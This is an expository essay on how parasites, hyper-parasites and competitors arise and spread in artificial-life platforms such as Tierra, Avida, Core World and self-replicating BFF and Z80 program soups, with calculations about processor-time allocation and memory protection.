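Distance protects a host population if parasites use up the hosts around them and die before they can reach others. For this to happen, offspring must stay close to their parents. The grid must also be large enough for some groups of hosts to escape, and hosts must spread into empty space faster than parasites spread through the hosts.

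Colizzi and Hogeweg tested what happens when the last condition fails. They made copying take longer, which burdens replicators but not parasites, and let both evolve. Up to a point, this favoured weaker parasites, because groups of replicators with mild parasites lasted longer. With somewhat longer copying times, the parasites became so weak that they died out, and in some runs the replicators then died out too. With still longer times, parasites overran the replicators before they could escape, and everything on the grid soon died.

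A short search limit doesn't provide this kind of protection if offspring can land anywhere. It only slows the parasites, and mainly once hosts have become scarce, because in a full soup nearly every parasite has a host within reach.

Tierra's early versions were closer to this second case. According to the Tierra manual, versions before 4.0 put each new program in the first gap that was large enough, counting from one end of memory, and that gap could be far from the parent. Later versions can place offspring near their parents, but under the standard settings an offspring may land up to 20 average program lengths away. This is four times as far as its parent can search, so a parasite's offspring can still end up among hosts that the parent could not have reached.

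## Who gets processor time, and who controls it

A parasite that can use a host's copy procedure threatens the host only if it leaves more offspring than the host. In Tierra, this depends on two operating system routines: the slicer, which gives out processor time, and the reaper, which deletes programs.

### The slicer and the reaper

Tierra's virtual CPUs take turns on a real processor. The slicer keeps the living programs in a circular queue and lets each execute a certain number of instructions, called its slice, before moving to the next. A newborn enters the queue just ahead of its parent, so every other program has a turn before the newborn first runs.

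Ray let users set each program's slice in proportion to its length raised to a power. If the power is 0, all programs get equal slices. If it is 1, a program twice as long gets twice as much time. Ray called a power of 1 "size neutral" because the system is then equally likely to execute any instruction, however long its program is. Powers below 1 favour short programs, and powers above 1 favour long ones.

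In the sample settings that Ray and colleagues distributed with the simulator, each slice is a random number of instructions from 0 to 50, averaging 25, regardless of the program's length.

Newborn programs join the reaper's queue at the bottom and the reaper deletes from the top, so a program rises as older ones die. An error moves a program up one more place, unless the program ahead has made more errors. Two of Tierra's instructions are hard to execute without an error, and a program that succeeds with one of them usually moves down a place. Under the sample settings, the reaper picks at random from the top 30% of the queue. The reaper ignores a program's length.

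### What a shorter genome is worth

Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the ancestor's copy loop takes 10 steps for each instruction it copies. Copying the ancestor's 80 instructions therefore takes 800 of the 813 steps it needs for each copy after its first, which leaves 13 for everything else. The parasite 0045aaa runs the same loop for only 45 instructions, so it should need 10 × 45 + 13 = 463 steps.

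With equal slices, the parasite therefore copies itself 813/463 = 1.76 times as fast as its host. This is close to the ratio of their lengths, 80/45 = 1.78. With a slicer power of *p*, the parasite's slice shrinks to (45/80)^*p* of the host's, and its relative speed becomes

(813/463) × (45/80)^*p*.

| Slicer power | Parasite's slice, as a share of the host's | Parasite's copies for each copy of the host |
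|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal slices) | 100% | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 58% | 1.02 |
| 1 (size neutral) | 56% | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.74 |

At a power of 1, the smaller slice cancels the parasite's advantage. The parasite is about 1% slower than its host, because the 13 extra steps they both take are a larger share of the work for a shorter genome.

These figures are for a parasite that always has a host within reach. With equal slices, parasites as a group can keep up with their hosts if about 57% of the parasites can reach a host. At a power of 0.9, about 96% would need to reach one. By the earlier approximation, only 92% of parasites can reach a host with a search limit of 200, even in a soup with 375 hosts. The same parasite, under the same memory rules, could therefore spread with equal slices and decline at a power of 0.9.

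The reaper limits how long a program has to reproduce, which makes the difference easier to see. In the sample log by Ray and colleagues, 881 programs died while the system executed its second million instructions, so the average program lived for about 1,135 steps. The ancestor finishes its first copy after 839 steps and its second after 1,652, so it would leave one offspring in that time. The parasite would leave two, because it would finish copies after 489, 952 and 1,415 steps. If slices were proportional to length, the same number of turns would give the parasite only about 640 steps, so it would also leave one offspring. Actual lifetimes vary, but a second offspring is a large advantage in a soup where most programs reproduce only once.

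### What happened in the runs

Ray's observations agree with this calculation. Small parasites proliferated in runs that favoured small size, and Ray stated that 0045aaa has an advantage over the ancestor in an environment that favours small programs.

Programs can also become small without becoming parasites. In runs that favoured small size, Ray saw programs of 22 instructions evolve that copied themselves without help. They needed 146 steps for their first copy, which made them more than three times as fast as 0045aaa. A parasite's advantage therefore depends on how efficient its hosts are, and 0045aaa would have no advantage over these programs.

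In the size-neutral runs, programs with lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. Ray did not report how common parasites were in these runs or whether they could invade. He wrote that he had studied ecology in detail only in communities under selection for small size. The long dominance of programs with lengths in the 80s suggests that short parasites did not take over, but they may still have been present.

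Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* provides some evidence that they were. He took the programs from a size-neutral run of six billion instructions, tested them in pairs to see how each affected the other, and sorted them into 26 types of behaviour. One type, named 0045aaa, dates from about two million instructions into the run, roughly when parasites appear in other runs. Tierra normally saves a genotype only after it has reached about ten living adults, so this one had presumably spread a little. Standish gave no figures for how common it became or how long it lasted.

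Size-neutral slices therefore don't seem to stop parasites from arising, which is unsurprising because the mutation and memory rules that produce them are the same. It is still unknown whether such slices stop parasites from spreading. In *Network Complexity of Foodwebs*, Standish (2010) later modified Tierra to record which genotypes matched each other's templates, and ran it with slicer powers of 1 and 0.95, producing about 2,000 interaction networks per run. He measured only the networks' complexity, but records of this kind could also show how often programs depended on their neighbours' code at each setting.

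### The price of paying by length

Setting the power to 1 removes the parasites' advantage, but it also removes the pressure on all other programs to stay short. Standish reports in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* that genomes then fill up with useless code. Eventually one program takes up more than half of the memory, which leaves no room for its offspring, and the run ends. Powers below 0.9 made genomes shrink instead.

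In a small pilot study, Standish tried powers from 0.9 to 1 and found the most complex programs at about 0.95. By the calculation above, a parasite like 0045aaa would have an advantage of less than 2% at that setting, so a modest shortage of hosts would cancel it.

Allocating time by length also gives programs a new way to get extra time. After 15 billion instructions in one run, Ray found a program with a genome of 36 instructions that reserved 72 cells of memory for each offspring. The slicer allocated time by the size of the reserved block, so each such program received twice the time that its genome length warranted. The program had evolved an extra step that doubled the length it requested, and a changed copy loop that counted down by two for every instruction copied.

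This program increased its share of a common supply of processor time without taking time from any particular neighbour. Tierra's default 70% threshold for division might have stopped it, because the program filled only half of the block it reserved.

Tierra offers another slicer, based on sunlight. It picks random points in the soup and gives the program at each point processor time according to how well the code there matches a pattern the experimenter chose. Longer programs are larger targets, so a 45-instruction parasite would receive time less often than its 80-instruction host. If the parasite had also lost the part of the genome that matched the pattern, it would receive less time at each hit. Code that plays no part in copying can therefore still benefit a program by getting it more processor time.

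### A call with no guaranteed return

Once a parasite's instruction pointer enters a host's copy procedure, the host's instructions control the parasite's virtual CPU. They can change its registers and move the pointer anywhere within the search limit. The return instruction at the end of the procedure can mutate like any other instruction in the host's genome, and Tierra does not check that a called procedure returns.

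The hyper-parasites that Ray found take advantage of this. One of them, 0080gai, is as long as the ancestor and differs from it in 19 instructions. Its copy procedure ends with a jump to its own reproduction loop, where the ancestor's has a return. It also measures itself again after every copy, which the ancestor does only once. When a parasite calls its code, the following happens:

1. The copy procedure first copies the parasite, as the ancestor's would.
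2. When the copy is complete, the instruction pointer jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop and does not go back to the parasite. The loop contains a divide instruction, so the parasite probably still gets this one offspring.
3. The pointer then runs through the hyper-parasite's self-examination, which puts the hyper-parasite's address and length in the parasite's registers.
4. From then on, the parasite's CPU makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

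The capture depends on the third step. If the registers still held the parasite's address and length, the CPU would keep copying the parasite even while running the hyper-parasite's code.

The parasite stays in the slicer's queue and keeps receiving processor time, but that time now produces the hyper-parasite's offspring. Ray (1996, *hyper-parasites*) described this as a program making itself parallel, and gave the example of a hyper-parasite that builds two offspring at once, one with its own CPU and one with a stolen CPU.

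The scheduler determines how much processor time a hyper-parasite gains by capturing a CPU. With equal slices, one captured CPU doubles the hyper-parasite's processor time. With slices proportional to length, a CPU captured from a 45-instruction parasite would add only 56%, because its slice would still depend on the parasite's length. The ancestor's self-examination adds 26 steps to its first copy, so the trap, which repeats it for every copy, would make copying only about 3% slower.

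In Thearling and Ray's later multi-CPU programs, each CPU received its own copy of the program's time slice. Hyper-parasites had already gained extra processor time by capturing other programs' CPUs. Tierra has no equivalent of Avida's virulence setting, which fixes a parasite's share of its host's time, or of the STEAL instruction, which takes energy. Theft of processor time evolved in Tierra from ordinary jumps and the permission to run a neighbour's code.

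### Execute permission exposes both sides

A program cannot stop others from running its code, but a program that runs another's code may not get its own CPU back. Ray wrote that running another program's code "creates a vulnerability". The risk comes with execute permission, because a program that only read its neighbour's code would keep its instruction pointer in its own genome.

Tierra's write protection does not help the parasite, because the hyper-parasite never writes to the parasite's memory. It changes registers in the parasite's virtual CPU, which are outside the soup, so the processor copies another genome even though the parasite's own is intact.

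Hyper-parasites can wipe out parasites by capturing their processor time. In a run of a billion instructions that Ray and colleagues traced, 69-instruction hosts and 31-instruction parasites dominated the soup together until a 70-instruction hyper-parasite appeared. It and its relatives drove the parasites to extinction. This sequence comes from a single run, but the mechanism explains why hyper-parasites can do more damage to parasites than resistant hosts do. A resistant host only denies a parasite the use of its code, while a hyper-parasite also uses the parasite's processor time to copy itself.

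With the parasites gone, the cooperating 61-instruction programs took over. Then 27-instruction cheaters appeared between them and captured the instruction pointers that passed from one cooperating program to the next.

A different platform could guarantee that a program regains control after running another program's code. The virtual computer could save the caller's registers whenever the caller's instruction pointer entered another program's code, then restore them and send the pointer back after a fixed number of steps. Hosts could then no longer capture a parasite's CPU permanently. But this would probably make parasites more common, because they could use their hosts' code with much less risk, and the hosts would lose one of the most effective defences that evolved in Tierra.

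## Memory that others can overwrite

Tierra does not let programs write to each other's memory, but several other platforms do. A program on those platforms can change its neighbour's instructions, and the neighbour's CPU then runs the changed code.

### Games in which programs destroy each other

Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) describes a game from 1961 in which programs shared an arena of about 10,000 memory cells. Each program tried to copy itself into free space and kill other players' programs. A program could read any cell, but players could protect up to 20 cells of each program. A program that probed another program's protected cell lost control of the processor to that program.

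One player wrote a program of only 15 cells that could find and kill others. It would have been immortal if programs could protect 20 cells, so the players lowered the limit. Another player ended the game with a 44-cell program that learned which cells other programs had left unprotected. It attacked a few cells above the start of a program, used the same distance again if the attack worked, and tried a different one if it lost control. Its offspring inherited a distance that had worked. Since all programs of one species protected the same cells, a distance that worked against one also worked against the rest.

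In Core War, which dates from 1984, programs can read, write and execute every cell in memory, and a program's process ends when it tries to execute a data cell (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Red Queen*). Programs commonly scatter data cells through memory, make many copies of themselves, or scan for enemies before attacking.

An early program called Dwarf writes a data cell into every fifth address, so it must eventually hit any stationary program of five or more cells. Another, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself one cell ahead and then runs the copy. If Imp passes through Dwarf's code, Dwarf's process will probably jump back onto one of the copies and run Imp from then on. This has the same effect as a hyper-parasite's trap in Tierra, but the victim doesn't have to enter anyone else's code.

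Core War programs don't evolve on their own, but Kumar and colleagues evolved them by having a language model rewrite the programs and keeping those that did best against all earlier winners. Programs didn't have to copy themselves to have descendants, so these runs provide little evidence about whether parasites would arise.

### What mutation did to Core World

In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) turned Core War into an evolving system, now known as Core World. They made the copy instruction occasionally write a random instruction in place of the intended one. The memory had 3,584 cells, and up to 220 instruction pointers could be active at once. Pointers died when they reached a data cell, so the system kept adding new ones at random.

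Every hand-written program eventually died out. The self-replicator that Rasmussen and colleagues used as a seed had eight instructions, and it stopped replicating if any of them changed or if a stray pointer entered its code. Some damaged programs kept running their copying loops and filled memory with copies of a single instruction. In one run, 2,859 of the 3,584 cells ended up holding the same comparison instruction.

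In some runs, a more durable structure emerged from a mixture of copy instructions and "split" instructions. The copy instructions mostly copied each other and the split instructions, and the split instructions created the new pointers that kept both kinds running. The order of the instructions hardly mattered, so a single error did little damage.

But this structure had no boundary. When two such structures touched, they changed each other, or as Rasmussen and colleagues put it, "Everything that meets has sex!" The researchers found it hard to tell an organism from its surroundings, and it would be just as hard to tell a parasite from its host.

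The operation radius determined how far away an instruction could read or write. Rasmussen and colleagues needed a radius of at least about 100 cells to get interesting structures. In one run where they extended it to the whole memory, the mixture of copy and split instructions took over almost every cell. The longer reach let one kind of structure spread widely, much as a long search limit gives Tierra's parasites access to nearly all hosts.

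According to *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution*, harmful mutations often drove Core World's populations to extinction. Tierra's write protection at least stopped neighbours from adding to the damage. However, Ray introduced templates and a smaller instruction set at the same time, so we can't tell from Tierra's success how much the write protection contributed. Later experiments show that write protection isn't strictly necessary.

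### Two programs on one tape

In the shared-tape soup of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, every program is 64 bytes long, and a meeting joins two programs into a 128-byte tape. The programs are in BFF, an extension of a minimal language called Brainfuck. BFF has an instruction pointer and two "heads" that mark the cells instructions read and change. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Zero ends loops, and the rest do nothing.

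Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a replicator that had arisen in one of their runs and replaced its useless bytes with blanks. Its first eight cells contain all the code it needs:

| Cell | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start the outer loop |
| 1 | Start the inner loop |
| 2 | Move the write head one cell left |
| 3 | Copy the byte at the read head to the write head |
| 4 | Move the read head one cell right |
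| 5 | Repeat the inner loop unless the byte at the read head is zero |
| 6 | Subtract one from the byte at the read head |
| 7 | Repeat the outer loop unless the byte at the read head is zero |

Cells 8 to 55 are blank, and cells 56 to 63 contain the same eight instructions in reverse order. When this program comes first in a pair, the meeting goes as follows:

1. The replicator occupies cells 0 to 63 of the joined tape and its partner cells 64 to 127. The instruction pointer and both heads start at cell 0.
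2. The write head moves one cell left. The tape wraps round, so the head lands on cell 127, the partner's last cell.
3. The program copies the byte in cell 0 to cell 127 and moves the read head to cell 1.
4. The byte there isn't zero, so the inner loop repeats and copies it to cell 126.
5. After 64 rounds, or 256 steps, the partner's half contains the whole replicator in reverse. The replicator reads the same in both directions, so the copy is exact.
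6. The loop continues past the middle of the tape, but now it copies each byte back to the cell it came from, which changes nothing. The run stops at a limit of 8,192 steps, and the computer separates the two halves.

The partner's code never runs, and its contents make no difference. The outer loop handles zeros. If the read head reaches a zero, the inner loop ends, the instruction in cell 6 lowers the zero by one to 255 (bytes wrap round too), and copying resumes.

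This ability mattered in a run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced in detail. The first replicator appeared at round 2,355 and could not tolerate zeros. A period of "zero-poisoning" followed, and then a new family of replicators took over.

### Whoever comes first

A replicator is the second program in half of its pairings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that the first program's code may then destroy it, but the replicator's own code can be just as dangerous to it.

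Suppose the first program contains no instructions. The instruction pointer passes through its 64 cells, enters the replicator and starts the copying loop. Both heads are still at cell 0, so the loop copies the first program over the replicator. It writes 59 bytes before overwriting the instruction that closes the loop. The replicator's code has thus copied an inert program, in reverse and with a few bytes missing, and destroyed the replicator. The rules of the soup therefore allow a kind of parasite that needs no code of its own.

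The first program doesn't have to be completely inert. In a random program, the main thing that prevents this outcome is a loop-closing instruction, which normally has no matching start and so ends the run before the pointer gets to the replicator. The chance that 64 random bytes contain no such instruction is

(255/256)^64 = 78%.

So a lone replicator should gain a copy in the 50% of its meetings where it comes first, and disappear in about 39% (50% × 78%). A line of programs with these odds has a 78% chance (39/50) of eventually dying out and a 22% chance of surviving.

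Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added this replicator to random soups in 1,000 runs, and replicators took over within 128 rounds in 22% of them. Without the added replicator, this happened in only three of 1,000 runs. The calculation ignores mutation and some rarer outcomes, so the close agreement may be partly luck. But it suggests that the main danger to a new replicator is that its copying code works for any program that comes before it.

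Once replicators are common, they are mostly paired with other replicators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did not count how many programs in their soups depended on others, but some of their other experiments produced forms of dependence. On a grid of 16-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, several kinds of replicator coexisted in what they describe as symbiotic ecosystems. In another experiment, in the Forth language, they replaced the separate programs with one tape of 65,536 bytes. A typical replicator there ended in a short loop that copied the front part of the next replicator along the tape instead of its own, so it could reproduce accurately only if that neighbour was of the same kind.

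The front parts in the Forth experiment did nothing when they ran. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that they served as a buffer. The computer started execution at random points on the tape, and starting in the middle of working code usually caused an error. A long stretch that did nothing made such a start less likely, but it also meant fewer copies.

### Finding a replicator and spreading it

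Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, and not through random mutation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, from the same Google team, have since revised this conclusion. They developed a test that recognises a replicator directly, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over the soup. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first replicator:

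| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| A soup in which programs meet in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions or the number 64 | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program apart. With the best mixture of byte values, random sampling needed about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. When Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 at each step, about as slowly as a soup changes, this mixture still needed only 1.9 million programs. With all byte values equally likely, the same slow process needed 950 million. Random change therefore beats the soup only if someone chooses a suitable mixture of bytes.

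Knierim and colleagues also ran soups in which they cancelled any meeting that combined copied pieces of code beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared but did not take over. Being able to overwrite a partner therefore matters more for the spread of replicators than for their first appearance.

### Removing the best copying instruction

Cicala and colleagues used a much larger soup, with 2^19 (524,288) Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. They divided it into 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128 programs, and gave each niche a polynomial to compute. A program that computes its polynomial correctly is much more likely to get a meeting (up to 100%, but lower the longer it runs) than one that fails (30%). Its partner is a neighbour in 95% of cases and otherwise a random program from the whole soup.

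The first successful replicators consisted of pairs of instructions, a "load" and a "push", and each pair wrote two bytes into the partner. They had no loop, so copying took up all 32 bytes. As these Load-Push replicators spread, they overwrote programs that could compute, and the number of solved polynomials fell. Later, they were replaced by replicators that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These needed only four bytes for copying, which left 28 for computation.

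Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and two related instructions, LDI and LDDR, so that they did nothing. Load-Push replicators still appeared, and another kind eventually replaced them. It used LDD, an instruction that copies a single byte, inside a loop that the programs had to evolve. In the version that Cicala and colleagues tested for robustness, this took 11 bytes.

The LDD replicators took over much more slowly than the LDIR replicators had, and did so consistently only when solving polynomials brought more meetings. Without that reward, the LDD takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds, while the LDIR takeover happened with or without it.

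Removing an instruction therefore delayed compact copying but did not prevent it, and copying never stopped. Cicala and colleagues deliberately left LDD working, so the experiment was not a serious attempt to suppress copying. If they had disabled LDD too, the Load-Push replicators would probably have remained dominant. But many Z80 instructions can write to memory, and a program can combine any of them into a copying routine. Deleting one instruction is likely to suppress a behaviour permanently only if no other instructions can produce it.

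If programs can overwrite each other, removing a special instruction for stealing or invading would not stop them from doing similar harm with ordinary writes. A rule that limits which memory a program may change is harder to get around because it applies to every instruction.

Such a rule can also be too strict. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* describes a one-dimensional system in which many small machines move along a shared tape and mark every cell they leave. A machine stops permanently if it enters a cell that another has marked or comes too close to another machine. The system can carry out any computation, but Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová prove that nothing in it can replicate nontrivially. Their proof applies only to systems of this type, but it shows that complete isolation can prevent reproduction as well as parasitism. Tierra avoids this problem by letting a parent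 write in a reserved block and then transfer it to the offspring.

### Parasites among numbers

In the 1950s, Nils Aall Barricelli gave an early report of parasites in shared memory. At the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he filled a row of up to 512 cells with whole numbers and let them copy themselves. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) reimplements the system.

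Each number determines how far away its copy goes. A 4 in cell 10 copies itself to cell 14, four cells to the right, and a negative number copies itself to the left. If cell 14 is empty, the 4 has in effect only moved. But if cell 14 contains −3, the 4 also makes a second copy three cells to the left of cell 10, in cell 7. A number can therefore make a second copy only if the cell it first copies itself to already contains another number.

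When two different numbers copy themselves into the same cell, a collision rule determines what the cell will contain. The simplest rule leaves the cell empty, while others put a new number there, which serves as a mutation. Numbers formed groups that reproduced together as a pattern. In worlds with a single collision rule, one simple pattern usually took over and evolution stopped.

Barricelli also reported parasites, patterns that could replicate only when a host pattern was present. The host might survive or die. The evidence for these parasites is still mainly Barricelli's own account. Ashford and colleagues note that he lacked the computing power to verify such properties rigorously. They confirmed that random numbers organise themselves into repeating patterns and extended the system to two dimensions, but they did not report a test of the parasites.

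### When every birth erases a neighbour

In a shared-tape soup, every program that reproduces destroys another. A useful definition of a parasite therefore needs more than harm to a neighbour, since that criterion alone would include every successful replicator.

*Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* limits parasitism to close, long-term relationships and excludes predators. By this standard, overwriting a partner is more like predation, because the two programs meet at random, interact once and separate. But the standard also excludes programs that get copied by a partner's code, and these programs are much more like Tierra's parasites than like predators.

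Barricelli's criterion, whether a pattern can replicate without a host, seems more useful. The BFF replicator in the example above copies itself just as well over a partner full of zeros. It takes its partner's space but doesn't use its code, so it is a competitor, not a parasite. Avida's programs also replace neighbours when they reproduce, and nobody calls them parasites for that. An inert program placed before a row of zeros produces nothing. It reproduces only if its partner has working copying code, so it is a parasite.

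The test that Knierim and colleagues use to find replicators pairs each program with random bytes, so a parasite that depends on a working replicator would nearly always fail it. To find such parasites, one would have to test each program twice, once with random bytes and once with a known replicator in the second position.

The soup of Cicala and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. They searched it for the byte sequences of known copying methods, and the number of programs that contained one closely matched the total population. Programs that had lost their copying code altogether must therefore have been rare, although the search did not show whether that code still worked in a given program.

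One reason may be that a program gains little by losing its copying code. In Tierra, a parasite benefits from being shorter, but all programs in a shared-tape soup have the same length, and a meeting produces at most one offspring however fast the copying is. Dropping the LDIR routine would free only four bytes for computation, and the program could then no longer copy itself over a partner that lacked working copying code.

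## Private memory in Avida and what stays shared

Avida isolates its organisms much more than Tierra or the shared-tape soups do, but they can still reproduce. Each organism has its own virtual CPU and memory, and by default none can read, run or overwrite another's code.

An organism can reproduce under these rules because it builds its offspring inside its own memory and the platform then places the offspring in the world. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida* that the space reserved for the offspring is an extension of the parent's memory. When the parent divides, Avida splits off the finished copy, gives it a virtual CPU and puts it in a cell of the grid.

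The memory is also circular, so an instruction pointer that runs past the last instruction returns to the first. In Tierra, the pointer would enter whatever code comes next.

### The first parasite's mutation in a private memory

The mutation behind Tierra's parasite 0045aaa created a second end label in the middle of a genome, which left the offspring without a copy procedure. Much the same error can happen in Avida. Organisms there usually don't measure their own length. According to Avida's *Instruction Set*, a page of the project's manual, they commonly use an instruction that checks whether they have just copied their end label. A mutant with a second end label would fare as follows:

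1. The mutant copies its genome only as far as the first end label and divides. Its offspring lacks the copy loop. (Avida allows the division only if the offspring is within the size limits that the experimenter has set.)
2. The offspring receives a cell, a virtual CPU and a memory that contains nothing but its own shortened genome.
3. It reserves memory for an offspring of its own and searches for the label of the copy loop. As Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, explain, this search covers only the organism's own genome. It finds no match, so Avida sets the target of the next jump to the instruction just after the search.
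4. In an example that Ofria and Wilke give, the jump comes right after the search and its two-instruction template. With that layout, the jump sends the pointer back to the template, and two steps later the pointer reaches the same jump again. The organism repeats these three instructions for the rest of its life.
5. With another layout, the pointer might get as far as a divide instruction. Avida would refuse the division, because an organism must first fill at least half of its offspring's memory.
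6. Sooner or later another organism's newborn takes over the cell, and the lineage ends.

Such failures are routine. Adami and Brown (1994) estimate in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* that more than 90% of mutations produce nonviable genomes.

The sterile mutant still does a little harm, because it occupies a cell and uses processor time until a newborn replaces it. By default, Avida has no equivalent of Tierra's reaper, and Ofria and Wilke warn that a whole population can lose the ability to reproduce and still persist because nothing removes it.

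### What the optional instructions allow

None of Avida's 26 default instructions lets an organism enter a neighbour's code. The version 2.0 manual and the 2015 manual both describe *jmp-head* as a jump that moves the pointer through the organism's own memory.

Experimenters can add other instructions. Avida's source file *cHardwareCPU.cc* lists some for sending and receiving messages and many for donating energy or resources. Messages carry numbers rather than code, and an organism gives nothing away unless it executes a donate instruction itself. The file also lists a "beg" instruction and others that donate to beggars. If an experimenter enabled both, organisms might evolve to beg without need. Some of these donate instructions first check whether the beggar needs the resource or is a relative, which would limit this cheating.

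Ofria and Wilke say that the configuration files let experimenters enable Tierra-style parasites, but they don't name the instruction responsible. They describe a more common option, the inject command, by which a parasite places its offspring inside another organism. Avida therefore had a way to allow parasites by the mid-2000s, several years before the 2011 date that *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* gives for Avida's parasite support. So for part of its long period without parasites, Avida lacked them because experimenters left the option switched off.

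### Why the designers separated the organisms

Avida grew out of work with Tierra. In 1992, Adami began rewarding Tierra's programs with extra processor time for adding numbers. The programs learned some simple tasks, but Adami found Tierra limiting as a tool for studying evolution. According to Ofria and Wilke, Avida's designers wanted to be able to configure the platform in detail, measure it precisely, and run all organisms in parallel.

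Adami and Brown gave two reasons for letting organisms interact only with their nearest neighbours, the first of which was speed. In Tierra, any program can affect any other through the reaper's queue, so it is impractical to spread a large run over many processors. A birth in Avida affects only the surrounding cells, so the processors need to exchange little information, and Adami and Brown expected speed to rise almost in proportion to the number of processors.

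Their second reason was diversity. When a better program arises in Tierra, it can displace programs anywhere in the soup at once. On a grid, its descendants have to spread from cell to cell, which gives other genotypes more time to adapt.

Avida could have met both aims without private memory. An organism that could run code in the eight cells around it would still interact only with its neighbours, and a run could still be spread over many processors.

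Adami and Brown did not mention parasites. The clearest sign that anyone meant to suppress them comes about a decade later, when Ofria and Wilke wrote that organisms may not read or write each other's genomes "so that Tierra-style parasites cannot form". This could describe either a purpose or a consequence. Ofria helped design Avida, so the remark is some evidence of what the designers intended in 1993, but it is weak evidence.

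### How long genotypes lasted

To test whether local interaction preserved diversity, Adami and Brown measured how long genotypes survived on each platform. A genotype here means all organisms with exactly the same genome. They found that the share of genotypes with age *τ* was roughly proportional to

*τ*^(−*D*) × exp(−*τ*/*T*).

A larger exponent *D* means old genotypes are rarer compared with young ones. Beyond age *T*, their numbers fall even faster.

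| | Tierra | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 40 | 20 |
| Genotypes | 184,767 | 121,703 |
| Organisms in the population | about 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Mutations per 1,000 executed instructions | 0.65 | 2 |
| *D* | 1.6 | 1.14 |
| *T* | 15 million instructions | 1,200 updates |

Avida measures time in updates, and organisms now execute an average of 30 instructions each per update. The two values of *T* are hard to compare because the units differ, but *D* has no units. Ignoring the exponential factor, genotypes ten times as old are about 40 times rarer in Tierra (10^1.6) and about 14 times rarer in Avida (10^1.14). Adami and Brown concluded that Avida's populations were more diverse and explored several evolutionary paths at once.

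The uncertainty in the exponent for Tierra is larger than the stated error of 0.05. Adami and Brown fitted only genotypes older than 10 million instructions, because Tierra doesn't record most short-lived ones. Between the ages of 10 and 100 million instructions, the exponential factor reduces the number of genotypes about 400-fold and the power law about 40-fold, so *D* describes the smaller part of the decline. Adami and Brown treated 1.6 as a lower limit. When they left out more of the younger genotypes, *D* moved towards 2, which would make the difference from Avida larger.

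A more serious difficulty is that the two platforms differ in more than the distance over which organisms interact. Tierra's programs could also run each other's code, so parasites may have changed how long genotypes lasted. Parasites might have driven out established genotypes, or they might have protected diversity, as 0045aaa seemed to do in Ray's test with hosts of different lengths.

Avida allows a cleaner comparison because its organisms keep their private memories both on a grid and in a well-mixed population. Ofria and Wilke report that the grid allows "a slightly more diverse population", so distance seems to preserve some diversity. We can't tell from the age distributions whether the absence of parasites increased or reduced that diversity.

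### Space and processor time

Organisms that cannot access each other's code can still harm each other through the things they share. The most basic of these is space, since every birth in a full world kills an organism.

In Avida, the experimenter sets the rule for which organism a newborn replaces. If the newborn replaces a random neighbour, about half of all organisms die before they have reproduced. If it replaces the oldest organism nearby, it replaces its own parent 40% of the time, according to Ofria and Wilke. Under both rules the platform determines which organism dies, so a lineage cannot evolve to attack a particular kind of neighbour, and the killing is competition rather than parasitism.

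Processor time works in a similar way. Avida gives each organism a share in proportion to its "merit", a number that rises when the organism performs a rewarded computation. Suppose 100 organisms have equal merit and execute 30 instructions each per update. If half of them start performing a computation that doubles their merit, they will execute 40 instructions each and the others only 20. The others lose a third of their processor time, although no other organism has entered their memory or captured their CPUs. But the faster organisms would reproduce just as well without the slower ones.

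Sharing processor time can still allow a more damaging kind of exploiter. Ofria and Wilke explain that if rewards took effect immediately, mutants that computed but never divided could take all the processor time, effectively stopping reproduction in the whole population. Avida therefore sets an organism's speed at the start of each reproductive cycle and keeps it constant until the organism divides. Rewards earned in one cycle take effect only in the next, for both parent and offspring, so an organism that never divides never benefits from them. Private memory would not have prevented this problem, because these mutants exploit the scheduler and don't need access to other organisms' memory.

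### A common pool of resources

Experimenters can also make the rewards run out. In one of the environments that Bryson and Ofria used, each of nine logic operations draws on its own resource. Every update, 100 units of the resource flow in and 1% of what is present flows out. An organism that performs the operation takes 0.25% of the supply, and its reward depends on how much it gets.

A short calculation shows how much organisms affect each other through this pool. If they perform an operation *n* times per update in total, the supply *R* settles where inflow equals outflow plus consumption:

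100 = 0.01*R* + 0.0025*nR*.

| Times performed per update | Supply | Units taken each time |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 10,000 | 25 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 909 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 99 | 0.25 |

An operation that few organisms perform earns a reward up to 100 times as large as one performed 400 times per update. An organism can therefore gain by switching to a resource that few others use, which explains why limited resources let several kinds of organism coexist in Avida.

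Each organism that uses the pool makes it less valuable to every other organism that performs the same operation, so an organism would earn the most if it were the only one performing it. A parasite, by contrast, does worse when its hosts disappear.

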